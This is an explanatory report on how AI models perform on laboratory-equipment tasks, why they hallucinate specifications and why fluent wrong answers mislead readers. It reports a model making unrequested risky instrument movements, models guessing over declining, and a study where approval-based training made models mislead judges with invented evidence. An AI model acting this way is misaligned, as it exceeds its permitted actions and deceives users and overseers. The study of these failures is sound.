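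Li and colleagues also swapped the images for ones from other questions of the same type, leaving the text unchanged. The eight models' average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The models were therefore using the images, but they still earned about half their usual marks with the wrong ones. Those marks probably came from the text and general knowledge of what tends to go wrong.

### How 4.41 out of 5 and 45.8% can both be true

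The different scales explain only a little of the gap. The lowest possible rating on the Lab Engineers benchmark is 1, so an average of 4.41 is (4.41 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 85% of the way from the worst score to the best, which is still far above 45.8%. The models can't explain the gap either, because those in LabOPBench are newer. The remaining differences are in the kind of question, the evidence and the marking.

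For a question about high back pressure, the expert answer in the Lab Engineers benchmark lists six causes: a blocked column, small particles in the column, microbial growth, a viscous mobile phase, plugged frits (the porous discs that hold the particles in) and salt that has come out of solution. The question doesn't describe a particular instrument, and no single cause is the right one. A reply that names most of these causes and suggests a sensible way to check them is correct, feasible and useful, so it deserves high ratings.

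A LabOPBench version of this problem might include a pressure readout and a photograph of a visibly cloudy water bottle, with microbial growth as the correct answer. LabOPBench required models to give one main cause and one solution, without alternatives, and the markers scored only the first substantive claim. A reply that began by blaming a blocked column could get at most 1 point out of 3, even if it named microbial growth in the next sentence. The chemists who rated the Lab Engineers replies might give the same text a 4 or 5.

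Whether the model gets a description or an image also matters. A chemist who types that a peak is tailing has already interpreted the chromatogram. A model answering the typed question starts from that interpretation, but in LabOPBench it has to read the image itself, and misreading was the most common error there. A person with good judgment who describes the symptoms accurately therefore does part of the work that models still do badly, but nothing protects the model's answer if the description is wrong.

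The Lab Engineers benchmark also gives marks for asking for missing information, whereas LabOPBench questions were written to be answerable from the information supplied, so a model that asked for more would rightly score badly. Because real requests for help are often incomplete, the Lab Engineers benchmark is the better guide to how a model would handle a conversation about a fault, while LabOPBench is the better guide to whether its first recommendation is right.

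The two results are fairly consistent. When an instrument fails, most of the causes a strong model lists are real possibilities worth checking, but the cause it ranks first is much less dependable, particularly if it is based on a photograph or screenshot.

### Naming equipment and reading its output

Models are much better at recognizing equipment than at judging how someone has set it up. Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research*, tested both skills with MaCBench, a set of 1,153 questions about images, about two thirds of them multiple-choice. Four models from 2024 named laboratory equipment correctly 77% of the time on average, but they averaged 46% on questions that required reasoning about laboratory scenes, such as comparing the hazards of two similar set-ups.

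The models were also uneven at reading instrument output. They averaged 35% on mass and NMR spectra and 24% on images from atomic force microscopes, which map a surface by moving a fine tip across it. On X-ray diffraction patterns, which show a crystalline material as a series of peaks, they found the highest peak in 74% of cases. Ranking the peaks by height takes several comparisons, any of which can make the answer wrong, and the models did it correctly in only 28% of cases.

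Alampara and colleagues also found that models performed nearly 35% better at identifying peak positions when the positions were given as text than when the models had to read them from an image. A chemist using one of these models would have done better to copy the numbers into the question than to attach a screenshot. Newer models probably read images better, but the errors in LabOPBench suggest that the problem remained in 2026.

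### Models at the controls

A few researchers have let models operate instruments, which tests a different ability from giving advice. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) connected four models to a real atomic force microscope. The models could search the instrument's documentation, write short programs to move the tip and record images, and analyse the results. Each model tried the same 100 tasks three times.

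GPT-4o did best, completing 65% of the tasks. It completed 88.3% of the tasks that depended only on the documentation, but 33.3% of the analysis tasks and 23.3% of the tasks that combined the two. Its most common error was writing a program that didn't work, even though it had the documentation and example code.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten GPT-4o in earlier tests on materials science questions, and it was also the best model on MaCBench. It scored 85.3% on the documentation tasks, nearly as high as GPT-4o. But it failed in 51.6% of all its attempts on the microscope, compared with 29% for GPT-4o. Mandal and colleagues conclude that a model that answers questions well in a field will not necessarily run its experiments well.

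One component of the system ran the microscope and another handled data, and Claude sent the task to the wrong one in 28.3% of its attempts. This makes the result a little less striking, because the failure was in coordinating software and had little to do with microscopy. But the team got similar results for Claude when they connected it in another way, so the fault wasn't specific to one piece of software. All four models are also now old.

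The models also did things nobody had asked for. In one case, GPT-4o was told only to change the cantilever, the small flexible arm that carries the tip, but it also made potentially risky tip movements. The team had already withheld the documentation for laser alignment and other critical operations, because a small coding error in those operations could seriously damage the instrument. When a model only gives advice in a chat, a person has to act on it before anything moves.

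Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) used simulators in *LabOSBench* to avoid the danger. They built on-screen controls for eight instruments, including electron microscopes, an X-ray diffractometer and a scanning probe microscope, and divided the work of running them into 96 steps. A model saw a screenshot and chose where to click, what to drag or what to type. People completed 92.4% of the steps on average, and GPT-5.5 completed 72.6%.

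Whole procedures were much harder. GPT-5.5 tried each of the eight procedures ten times and succeeded in 26.3% of its attempts. Its success rate was 60% to 80% on three instruments and zero on the other five. On the scanning electron microscope, it completed 83.3% of the steps when it could start each one afresh, but it never completed the whole twelve-step procedure.

Long procedures are hard partly because one failed step spoils the run. If a model has the same chance p of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 95% per step, it would complete twelve steps in about 54% of attempts, and the twenty steps of the longest procedure in about 36%.

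The published figures don't follow this formula closely. GPT-5.5 completed 62.5% of the eight X-ray diffraction steps in isolation. The formula would give it a 2% chance of finishing the whole procedure, but it finished 60% of the time. Evidently, either its success at one step wasn't independent of its success at the others, or the steps were harder in isolation than within a run. Zou and colleagues ran each isolated step only twice, so the percentages are rough.

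The software around a model also changed the scores. GPT-5.5's score rose from 72.6% to 81.4% of steps inside GTA1, a framework for operating computers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.0% by itself, 65.8% in one framework and 45.6% in another. For this reason, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that such a score describes the model together with its software and surroundings, not just the model.

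The type of step mattered most. GPT-5.5 completed 81.5% of the steps for configuring a measurement, such as choosing a scan rate from a menu, but only 50% of the steps for switching on and aligning the instrument. Alignment and focusing require the operator to look at the result, decide whether it is good enough and adjust again. Both are probably harder in a laboratory, because the simulators leave out hardware delays, uncertain calibration and the ways real equipment breaks down.

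## How invented and misattributed specifications arise

A language model that hasn't learned a pump's pressure limit often gives a number anyway, whereas a person who doesn't know the limit will usually look it up or say so. Sometimes the number is invented, meaning that no such product has it. Other times it is misattributed, because the figure is real but belongs to a similar product or holds only under other conditions. Both errors often arise when the correct figure was rare in the model's training text.

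### Rare figures and similar names

Training adjusts a model's weights only slightly for each piece of text, so the model may be unable to reproduce a figure that appears only in one manual and on a few dealers' websites.

Similar products make this worse. Agilent's ZORBAX C18 columns share most of their name, but the highest recommended pH is 8 for the SB, 9 for the Eclipse Plus and 11.5 for the Extend. A question about the SB-C18 is worded almost the same as one about either of the others. If training has linked "SB" only weakly to the number 8, the model's probabilities will mostly reflect which columns appear more often in the training text. The model might compute 0.45 for 9, 0.30 for 8 and 0.15 for 11.5 (these numbers are also made up). The program would then most likely print 9, which is Agilent's figure for the Eclipse Plus.

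Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that we should expect some errors of this kind after the first stage of training, in which a model learns only to predict text. In their opening example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

No pattern predicts a birthday, so a model can give the right one reliably only if the date was in its training text. The share of birthdays that are missing can be estimated with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model will probably get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.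 This holds even if every statement in the text is true, but it requires the model's probabilities to be well calibrated, which this stage of training encourages. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version that didn't allow for answers such as "I don't know".

Instrument specifications fit this argument less well than birthdays do. The full formula subtracts several correction terms, one of which is 2 divided by the number of plausible wrong answers. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so this term is about 0.5%. If a column's pressure limit were always one of five common values, a guess would often be right. There would be four wrong answers, so the term would be 2/4, or 50%. That would more than cancel the 20%, and the theorem would no longer guarantee any errors.

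Specifications also follow patterns. Columns with smaller particles need higher pressures and usually have higher pressure limits, so a model can make a reasonable guess about a column that was never in its training text. But the guess will be wrong for a product that departs from the pattern, and the reader can't tell from the answer that it was a guess.

### Why tests reward guessing

Developers could train a model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues point out that a simple system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed database and a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that models still guess after further training because most of the tests developers compete on reward guessing.

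Suppose a test has 100 questions about specifications. A model knows 60 of the answers, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 30% chance of being right. If it guesses on all 40, it gets about 12 right and 28 wrong. The usual scoring gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so the model scores about 72. An otherwise identical model that declines to answer those 40 scores 60 and ranks lower, even though it gave no false specifications.

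Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for errors to match. For a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, although the paper lists it as 2. The table applies the rule to the two models in the example.

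| Points for a wrong answer | Model that guesses on all 40 | Model that declines all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 72 | 60 |
| −1 (threshold of 50%) | 44 | 60 |
| −3 (threshold of 75%) | −12 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, give no credit for "I don't know". ChemBench also gives no credit for a refusal. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than declining when the search finds nothing useful.

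The main objection to this explanation is that it identifies an incentive without measuring its effect. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both scoring rules and compare the results. Developers can also reward different behaviour in training from what public leaderboards reward.

The paper acknowledges other gaps. Its categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" treat all errors alike, although a pressure limit 10 bar too high matters far less than one that is twice the true value. The paper also leaves out errors that depend on something the user didn't mention, such as which C18 column is in the instrument.

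### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience that does penalize wrong guesses. In October it removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, and corrected faulty ones. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and models answer each one once, in their own words and without tools. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of questions a model couldn't answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining:

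hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

In the example above, the model that always guessed would have a rate of 100%, and the one that declined would have a rate of 0%.

The table combines results from two Artificial Analysis publications, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026). Each model ran at its highest effort setting.

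| Model | Setting | Month | Right answers (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | November | – | 59 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | November | – | 55 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | October | about 65 | 50 | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | October | 58 | 11 | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | October | 48 | 4 | about 2 |

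The last column is calculated from the two before it. Claude's percentage of right answers is calculated from its overall score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% means that it guessed in most of those cases, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong. Only Claude Fable 5.2 had a higher share of right answers, so Astra's share was at least the 65% that Claude Opus 5.5 got, and Astra gave wrong answers to at most about 21 of every 100 questions. Argon nearly always declined when it didn't have the right answer, so it declined about half of all the questions. Someone who asks only about well-known facts would hardly notice Astra's guessing, but it matters for a specification that few documents contain.

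According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a language model wrote the benchmark's questions from academic and industry sources in six broad fields, so they are not specifically about laboratory equipment. A model's rate on instrument specifications could be higher or lower than its rate on the benchmark, and a chat product that searches the web may do better than the same model without tools.

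These results support the objection to the scoring argument. The developers compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet their models' rates range from 4% to 59%, so right-or-wrong scoring doesn't force a model to guess. Rates can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut its rate on the older set of questions from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate was 50% on the new set, and its successor's rate rose to 59%. A model can also get more answers right without guessing much more. Out of every hundred questions, Gemini 4 Carbon got ten more right than Argon and only two or three more wrong.

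Artificial Analysis has adopted something close to what Kalai and colleagues proposed. In its overall ranking of models, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the score and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%. The guessing model in the example would gain 1.2 points from its 12 extra right answers but lose 5 points for guessing.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

A model can also repeat an error from its training text. The best-known case is "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that doesn't exist. An electron microscope forms images with a beam of electrons instead of light, and a scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps that beam across the surface of a sample. "Vegetative" is a term from bacteriology for growing cells, as opposed to dormant spores, and doesn't describe any type of microscope.

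Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced "vegetative electron microscopy" to two unrelated accidents. *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two papers in columns in the 1950s, and digitizing them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase also appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. This was probably a translation error, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

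Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn papers, reported that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper on wastewater. The chemist commented on it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site where people discuss published research. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov then searched for other examples. He suggested that the phrase came from merging two columns of text, after finding a 1959 article in which "vegetative" stood directly opposite "electron microscopy".

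Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024, citing compromised peer review among other problems. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in another paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-2 and BERT, two early models, did not produce it. GPT-3 produced it consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In one test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained the phrase. The team thinks the models most likely learned it from CommonCrawl, an enormous collection of web pages. A filter could remove the phrase from future training text, but it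 would also remove articles that explain the mistake.

The snippets led towards the phrase, so these tests don't show that a model would recommend vegetative electron microscopy to someone who asked how to image a sample. Language models can't be the original source of the phrase, since the Iranian papers came out before GPT-3. The newest models in the tests date from 2024. Later models may still complete the snippets the same way, or they may have learned from the news coverage that the phrase is a mistake.

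### Published papers that name the wrong microscope

A paper that names a real but wrong instrument is much harder to spot than one with a nonsense phrase, which is easy to search for. Richardson, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread misidentification of scanning electron microscope instruments*, looked for such misidentified instruments in materials science papers. Many scanning electron microscopes add a banner to each image that can show the manufacturer, the model and settings such as the voltage. The team used software to read the banners in published images, then compared them by eye with the microscope named in the text.

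One study started with 1,067,108 articles published in 50 journals since 2010. Scanning electron microscope (SEM) images appeared in 174,046 of them, and software could identify a microscope from the image banner in 11,314 of those.

| Microscope named in the article's text | Articles | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The one in the banner | 6,115 | 54.0 |
| None | 2,799 | 24.7 |
| A different one | 2,400 | 21.2 |

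In 1,831 of the 2,400 mismatches, both the manufacturer and the model were wrong. To check the method, one of the researchers read 150 of the flagged articles in full. One had been flagged because of the team's own labelling error, and in 32 others the images came from several microscopes but the text didn't list them all. If the same proportions hold for all 2,400, roughly 1,900 have neither explanation, or about 17% of the articles with readable banners.

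The rate for the whole field is unknown because most articles with SEM images had no banner that the software could read, and the team chose journals in which PubPeer users had already found signs of misconduct. Richardson and colleagues suspect that paper mills, businesses that mass-produce fraudulent papers, caused many of the mismatches. A later case study, *Incomplete and mismatching descriptors of scanning electron microscopy (SEM) and SEM microscopes*, offers a more innocent explanation, that some researchers may have paid an outside laboratory to take the images and not said so.

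Whatever the cause, the text is wrong about the equipment. Suppose a paper states that its images came from a Philips XL30 at 10 kV, but another company's microscope took them. A model trained on that paper may link those settings to the XL30, and a user who searches for confirmation may find the same paper. The study by Richardson and colleagues shows that a peer-reviewed article can be a poor source for what an instrument did, let alone what it can do. They didn't test language models, so the study doesn't show how often such errors reach a model's answers.

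### Real features described wrongly

Software documentation offers some evidence on whether models more often invent features or misdescribe real ones. Like an instrument manual, it tells users what a product does and under what conditions. For *DoGBench*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents, models that can run commands and edit files. Each agent received an open-source project's files and had to decide whether the user documentation needed changing and, if so, change it.

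The team audited 1,267 of the resulting edits. Technical inaccuracies (false statements about real features) appeared in 36.6% of them, and fabricated content, such as a command option that doesn't exist, in only 6.1%.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly wrote that Helm 4, a program for installing and upgrading other software, uses a method called Server-Side Apply by default for both installations and upgrades. This is true of new installations, but software installed with Helm 3 keeps the older method unless the user switches. The model explained this distinction later in the same text. Liu and colleagues found many cases like this, in which an agent presented something true under narrow conditions as true in general. Someone who quotes the 60 °C limit of the ZORBAX Extend column without mentioning the lower limit at high pH makes the same mistake.

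The team also examined the record of each agent's work. In 33.1% of the submissions, the agent found related material but stopped before reaching the code or test that would have settled the question, then filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 26.3%, it read relevant evidence but misinterpreted it or drew too broad a rule from it. Agents therefore made errors even when the right source was available, and questions about laboratory equipment carry the added risk of retrieving the wrong instrument's manual.

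The six-to-one ratio may not apply to laboratory equipment, because these agents could consult the product's own files and a model that answers from memory probably invents more. The boundary between the two categories is also unclear, and Liu and colleagues accept that the Helm error could reasonably count as a hallucination. Two of the paper's authors work for Promptless, which builds documentation agents, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. But if the pattern does hold for instruments, checking that a product and its features exist will catch only a minority of the errors.

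## Why a wrong but fluent answer survives a quick reading

Readers may notice a product that doesn't exist, but a real column with another column's pH range doesn't look odd, and neither does a true statement that leaves out its conditions. Readers miss such errors mainly because they take writing that is detailed and easy to read as a sign that the content is true, they often don't know enough to see the mistake, and checking an answer takes much longer than reading it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on translation, general knowledge, programming and journalism, so it applies to laboratories only indirectly.

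### Ease and detail as signs of truth

Psychologists call the ease with which people feel they take in information processing fluency. Plain wording, clear print and repetition make a statement easier to process. People tend to find such statements more believable, even though none of these features makes a statement true.

With human writers, this habit makes some sense. Suppose half the people who reply to a question about a pump know the answer. Of those who know, 90% write a clear and detailed reply, but only 30% of the others manage to. The chance that the writer of a clear, detailed reply knows the answer is then

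P(knows | clear reply) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

A language model writes clearly whether or not it has learned the figure it gives. Suppose a reader assumes that an answer is 50% likely to be correct. If 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones are clearly written, a clear answer is still only 50% likely to be correct. A reader who has learned from colleagues and manuals that clear writers usually know their subject will therefore trust the model too much.

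In an early experiment on this, Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 people five machine-translated news passages, one after another, and asked how much they trusted the system. After each passage, participants saw a human translation of the same text. For the fourth passage, one group saw another good translation, a second saw an awkward one, and a third saw one that read well but had the wrong meaning.

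Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the awkward translation (p < 0.001). After the misleading translation, trust fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation (p = 0.18).

This doesn't show that the misleading translation had no effect. Only 28 people saw it, and their reactions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.50. A rough 95% range for the average change is

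−0.21 ± 2.05 × 1.50 / √28 ≈ −0.8 to +0.4

Trust could therefore have fallen by as much as 0.8 points. The pilot also used only one example of each kind of error. The awkward passage was so hard to follow that half of the readers who had understood every other passage misunderstood it, so they had good reason to trust it less. Martindale and Carpuat didn't check whether the third group had understood the human translation, and some of those readers may never have realized that the machine had misled them. The pilot is therefore only weak evidence that awkward wording reduces trust in a system more than a false meaning does.

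The evidence on detail is better. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, and the questions were multiple-choice exam questions or trivia. In the part that tested length, 179 participants saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence.

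Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The team measured this by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect judgment, participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to matter.

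This result reflects detail rather than ease of reading, since a long explanation takes more effort to read than a nine-word reply. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the participants read superficially and used length as a cue. They cite a similar result from an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, in which readers found longer peer reviews more persuasive and informative although the content was the same. Experience with scientific writing may therefore do little to prevent this effect.

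A model can also score higher by giving a longer answer. In *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that the small model GPT-4o-mini scored highest at naming the hazards in a laboratory scene, with 67.85%. It listed more hazards than the other models, so more of them matched the official answers. When every model had to name exactly three, five or ten hazards, o3-mini and the larger GPT-4o both outscored it.

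Readers might judge answers more critically if they could compare several. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters using an AI assistant to write headlines. They rated suggestions that came with different kinds of explanation, including deliberately false accounts of why the model had chosen the headline. When they rated each suggestion separately, their trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly by kind of explanation, but they placed the suggestions with false explanations lower when ranking them side by side.

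Someone with a failing pump usually sees one answer at a time, like the participants in the first part of that study. But a headline has no single correct version, and an explanation of why a model chose one is harder to check than a pressure limit. The study shows that people can overlook a false explanation when they have nothing to compare it with, but it doesn't show how often they would overlook a false specification.

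### Readers who don't know the answer either

Even a careful reader can spot an error only by knowing something that contradicts it. In the multiple-choice part of their study, Steyvers and colleagues had 200 participants choose their own answers after seeing the model's. With help from GPT-3.5, participants got 51% right, while the model alone got 52%. With PaLM2, the figures were 45% and 47%. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. In the cases where they chose a different answer, theirs was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time.

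Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not measurably better at judging the answers. This is weak evidence about experts, because few participants had specialist training and the team didn't test their knowledge.

A trained chemist would have done much better on the chemistry questions, but people mostly ask a model about things they don't know, where their training helps least. People learn from experience which values are plausible, and a misattributed specification is usually plausible. A chemist with twenty years' experience of liquid chromatography would reject a recommended column temperature of 600 °C, but might accept 60 °C for a column whose limit is 40 °C, because many columns tolerate 60 °C.

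Faulty reasoning can also survive a quick reading. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o was asked to choose the pair of chemicals most likely to be more toxic together than the sum of their separate effects. It chose two toxic solvents and explained that both damage the body in similar ways. The answer was wrong because the effects of those two solvents only add up, but the explanation sounds sensible. A reader needs to know some toxicology to reject it, and a person who asks this question may not know enough.

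Programming is a useful comparison because programmers can run the answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked ten students with Python programming experience to judge programs that small models had written. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases, but they still accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs from a model that had only learned to imitate correct solutions. They typically tried two or three simple inputs, which a program can handle correctly and still fail on harder ones. The laboratory equivalent would be to run one easy sample after changing a method and conclude that the new settings work.

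Wen and colleagues also cite *Who Answers It Better?* by Kabir and colleagues (2023) as evidence that people approve flawed answers when those answers are wordy. That study compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with those on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

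Even expert reviewers can miss an error outside their own specialty, which may be how the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" got into print.

### Checking takes longer than reading

The third cause affects even readers who know the subject and suspect an error. A person can read the constructed answer about the missing peak in about half a minute. If finding the right page for each of five claims takes five minutes, checking them takes 25 minutes, or about fifty times as long. (The times are only illustrative, and a person with the manual open would be faster.)

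Whether a check seems worthwhile depends on how likely the reader thinks an error is. If p is the chance of an error, L is the time an undetected error would cost, and c is the time a reliable check takes, the check saves time on average when

p × L > c

If a wrong flow rate would waste an hour and checking it takes five minutes, the check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 5/60, or about 8%. If the true chance is 20% but a fluent answer leads the reader to estimate 2%, the reader will skip a worthwhile check. For a pressure limit, where an error could waste two working days and ruin a column, the threshold falls to about half a per cent.

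An audit of a well-known AI test shows how wrong answers can get through when experts have little time to check them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of very hard academic questions, organized by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tested its software on the biology and chemistry questions and noticed errors in the official answers. It then examined the answers using human review and AI analysis.

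FutureHouse concluded from published literature that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were incorrect or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

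The exam's makers accepted that there was a problem. The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that by September 2025 Scale AI had revised the paper in response and found a lower error rate of 18% in its own checks. Even at that rate, almost one in five official answers was wrong despite the review. The gap between 18% and the roughly 30% in the post's title also shows that experts with more time can still disagree about what counts as an error, particularly when "misleading" is one of the categories.

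The exam's purpose may have made the problem worse. Its makers wanted questions that language models couldn't answer, and a model will usually appear to fail a question whose official answer is wrong. If people submit 100 questions, 10 of which have wrong official answers, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 90, it fails 18 sound questions and appears to fail all 10 faulty ones. If the organizers keep only those 28 questions, 10 of them, or 36%, have wrong official answers. An error rate of 18% or 29% therefore doesn't mean that experts who spend a few minutes checking ordinary chemistry answers would let through that many mistakes.

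People wrote the exam's answers, so the audit is evidence about how much effort checking takes, not about the fluency of models. But human solutions can also be fluent but wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later effort to check and revise the exam, has one category for solutions whose reasoning looks correct but contains subtle errors, and another for wrong reasoning stated with unjustified certainty.

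Checking an answer is easier with the source at hand, but it can still take a long time. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave three AI tools up to 300 documents about the legal dispute over TikTok in the United States and asked questions a journalist might ask. One researcher compared the answers with the documents sentence by sentence and found unsupported statements in 12 of the 40 answers. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT, running GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the documents.

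The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they presented one person's opinion as an established fact, or described a document's purpose with no basis in the text. Hagar and colleagues point out that these errors are harder to spot than a wrong date because they sound plausible and fit what the reader expects. A reader has to find the source passage and understand it in context to catch them, and the team warns that this may take as much time as the tool saved.

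Similar errors can occur with instrument documents. An application note might report that one laboratory ran a column at a certain temperature for a month without trouble. If a model turns this into a rating for that temperature, the number will match the source, and a reader who searches the document only for the number will think the claim is correct. The sample of 40 answers is too small to give precise error rates. Legal documents also contain far more opinion than a table of specifications, so the result probably applies better to application notes and troubleshooting guides than to data sheets.

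### How training on approval can make errors more convincing

Training can also affect how easily readers catch a model's errors. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge many answers, for example by choosing the better of two. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

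Training a language model with a reward model based on human judgements works well when people approve of answers for being correct. But if the judges favour long, confident answers and can't see the errors, the reward model will learn the same preferences. The language model can then raise its score either by being right more often or by being more persuasive when it is wrong.

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens. They gave two small models further training of this kind, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. The story model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The team used two reward models for this task, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on judgments of arguments about stories. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the way the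 students checked programs.

People then judged the models' answers, with three minutes for a story question and ten for a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

| Task and source of reward | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Story questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

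The models' accuracy barely improved. On the story questions, the training made their arguments for wrong answers more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. One answer included made-up economic statistics, which a reader cited as a reason for agreeing with it. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the human judge tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes.

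When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not the extra training, caused the problem.

Later work casts doubt on how well these results represent ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, the shortened text didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the language model usually had to guess. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded.

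Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the first row of the table. They supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, so the missing text had mattered. Even with the shortened stories, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, although it had fallen in their rerun of the original experiment.

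Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the training for the second or third row, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They also didn't ask people to judge the new model's answers. The retest shows that training on predicted approval can improve accuracy under better conditions, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors became more or less convincing. They still write that training on approval clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

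Wen's team replied in a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that cutting off long texts is common in widely used training software. They say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long source for every answer.

The critics are right that the original paper should have described these conditions, because readers took it as evidence about standard training. But the reply's point matters for questions about equipment. Someone comparing two answers about a column's pressure limit often won't have the data sheet open, and will probably prefer the answer that sounds more expert. Their approval is much like that of a reward model that wasn't given the story. An automatic grader with the correct figure would reward accuracy, so the effect on current models depends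 on how their developers combine the two kinds of feedback.

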